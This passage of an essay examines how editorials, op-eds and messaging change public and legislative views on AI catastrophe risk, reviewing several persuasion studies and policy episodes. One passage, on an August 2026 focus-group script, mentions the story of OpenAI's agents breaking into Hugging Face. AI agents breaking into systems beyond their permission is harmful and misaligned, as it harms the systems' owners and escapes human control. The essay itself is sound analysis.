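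Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, gives the researchers' estimate that the Times had only a 10 percent chance of endorsing George W. Bush that year. To see why this matters, suppose there are 100 elections between a Democrat and a Republican, and each is the better candidate in 50. A liberal paper endorses the Democrat in 49 of the elections where the Democrat is better and in 41 of those where the Republican is, so only 54 percent of its Democratic endorsements are right. It endorses the Republican in the other ten elections and is right in nine of them. A reader who knows the paper's leaning should ignore most of its endorsements of Democrats and take its rare endorsements of Republicans very seriously.

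By this reasoning, The Economist's April 2026 editorial abandoning a laissez-faire approach to AI should have persuaded more readers than the Washington Free Beacon's mockery of a slowdown, because The Economist usually favors free markets. But this is only an inference from elections. Most readers know which party their newspaper prefers, but far fewer know its position on AI, so they may not notice when that position is surprising.

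### Tests of arguments about AI catastrophe

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tested seven articles and videos, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME essay. About 50 Americans saw each one and estimated the chance of human extinction before and after. Yudkowsky's essay raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. An item from The Economist raised it by about 8 points, and an earlier TIME essay, co-written by the nonprofit's founder, raised it by about 4. In an earlier round of tests, on 500 Americans and Dutch people, the average rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, according to the nonprofit's *Paper Summary*.

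These figures probably overstate the effect. Neither round had a control group, and people who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming essay can guess which answer the researchers expect. With so few people per item, the difference between 11 points and 8 could easily be due to chance.

The same group asked whether laboratories should pause for six months. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that, on average, 24 percent said yes beforehand and 39 percent afterwards. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories didn't act, rose from 22 to 35 percent. Another 37 percent had initially answered "maybe" to the six-month pause, which may help explain why about 60 percent supported it in a 2023 poll cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Much of the support in such polls may be tentative, and an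 essay may mostly move people from "maybe" to "yes".

Hoes and Gilardi, whose experiments did have a control group, found a smaller effect. Belief in a catastrophe rose on a five-point scale, but on a ten-point scale it rose by only 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, they tested headlines, and a complete essay might have a larger effect.

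The effect also depends on whether readers see counterarguments. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts describes showing people one of several arguments that AI is dangerous, with counterarguments listed underneath. Participants lowered their estimates of the danger much more often than they raised them, even when they called the argument fairly compelling. In later rounds the researchers removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. The reply that Zeteo published after Nate Soares's essay may therefore have made the essay much less persuasive, at least to people who read both.

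Soares did better when he could answer objections himself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him, raising common counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest didn't change theirs.

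People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. This fits the finding that professionals are harder to persuade, but the audience was unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate beforehand was far above the median of 5 percent among AI researchers in a similar 2023 survey. This study also had no control group, and the speaker helped write it.

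Extinction may be a poor subject for getting people to act, even if it changes their beliefs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, including jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Jobs came first, children second and extinction last. The survey didn't measure whether any message changed minds, and a message can be unappealing and still frighten people. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which message worked best, but no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last.

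A real incident may make the danger more believable than a warning does. In the summer of 2026 the messaging firm Engagious had focus groups of conservatives and liberals use dials to rate a script as they heard it. In July, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard the story, and many were horrified.

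The July result suggests that some people discount a company head's warning that his own product is dangerous, perhaps because they take it for advertising. By the logic of endorsements, the warning should be very persuasive because it is a surprising admission. However, the firm also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds and didn't assign people to versions at random, so the Hugging Face story may not explain the whole difference. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and an emergency off-switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a writer who wants these rules may not need to convince readers that extinction is likely.

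### From readers to lawmakers

Even a large change in public opinion may not change policy. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters give an issue low priority, officials and interest groups largely determine the outcome. They also describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. AI has been in the news far more since then. If voters still give it low priority, an essay that reaches a few dozen legislative staff could matter more than one that reaches half a million ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that experiments on individuals don't show how stories about AI affect institutions' agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

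Lawmakers use op-eds. Coppock and colleagues cite earlier research claiming that lawmakers routinely circulate them during debates to win over other members. On AI, State Senator Scott Wiener's office cited Yoshua Bengio's support for SB 1047 in a press release. There is no known count of how often lawmakers have quoted AI editorials or guest essays in hearings, bill analyses, veto messages or speeches. Even a complete count would show only that lawmakers found the articles useful, since a senator who has already decided how to vote will quote whichever newspaper agrees.

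Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's article in Fortune months after he introduced the bill, so in his case the influence ran partly from the bill to the article. Bernie Sanders likewise presented his bill on data centers before defending it in The Wall Street Journal. An essay can still win votes for an existing bill, but it can't be the source of the bill's contents.

Timing is also weak evidence that an opinion piece changed policy. The Senate deleted the moratorium on state AI laws less than four weeks after Amodei's essay against it, but so many state officials also opposed the moratorium that the Senate might well have voted the same way without the essay. The Economist called for government intervention in April 2026, and President Trump signed an order on frontier models that June, but both were responding to Anthropic's Mythos model.

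Failure is equally hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times's editorial board supported SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it, but the editorial could still have made him more willing to sign a weaker bill a year later. Yudkowsky's essay came up at a White House briefing in 2023, but the policy the press secretary cited in reply predated it.

Successive drafts of a bill would be better evidence. If a new clause closely matched an unusual proposal in an essay, and staff emails showed that the drafters had read the essay, it would be a likely source. This could show where an idea came from, but not whether the bill would have passed without the essay.

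Researchers can also test a newspaper's influence when it changes its position. Coppock and colleagues describe a study of British papers that switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, which compared their readers with other people and found a large effect. Researchers could study The Economist's change of April 2026 in the same way if they had surveys from before and after it. For example, if support for AI regulation rose by ten points among its readers and by seven among similar people who read other papers, the news about Mythos would explain about seven points, and The Economist's coverage, including the leader, perhaps the other three.

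The most convincing test would be to send an unpublished essay to randomly chosen state legislators and compare how many of them later sponsor or vote for an AI bill with how many in a group that didn't receive it. If the essay changed legislators' votes as much as the op-eds in Coppock and colleagues' study changed professionals' opinions, by about 12 percentage points, the experiment would need roughly 280 legislators in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 5 points, it would need about 1,600 in each. California's legislature has 120 members, so an experiment there could reliably detect an effect only if the essay changed about a quarter of the votes. The United States has enough state legislators, more than 7,000, but researchers would have to find similar bills in many states at once.
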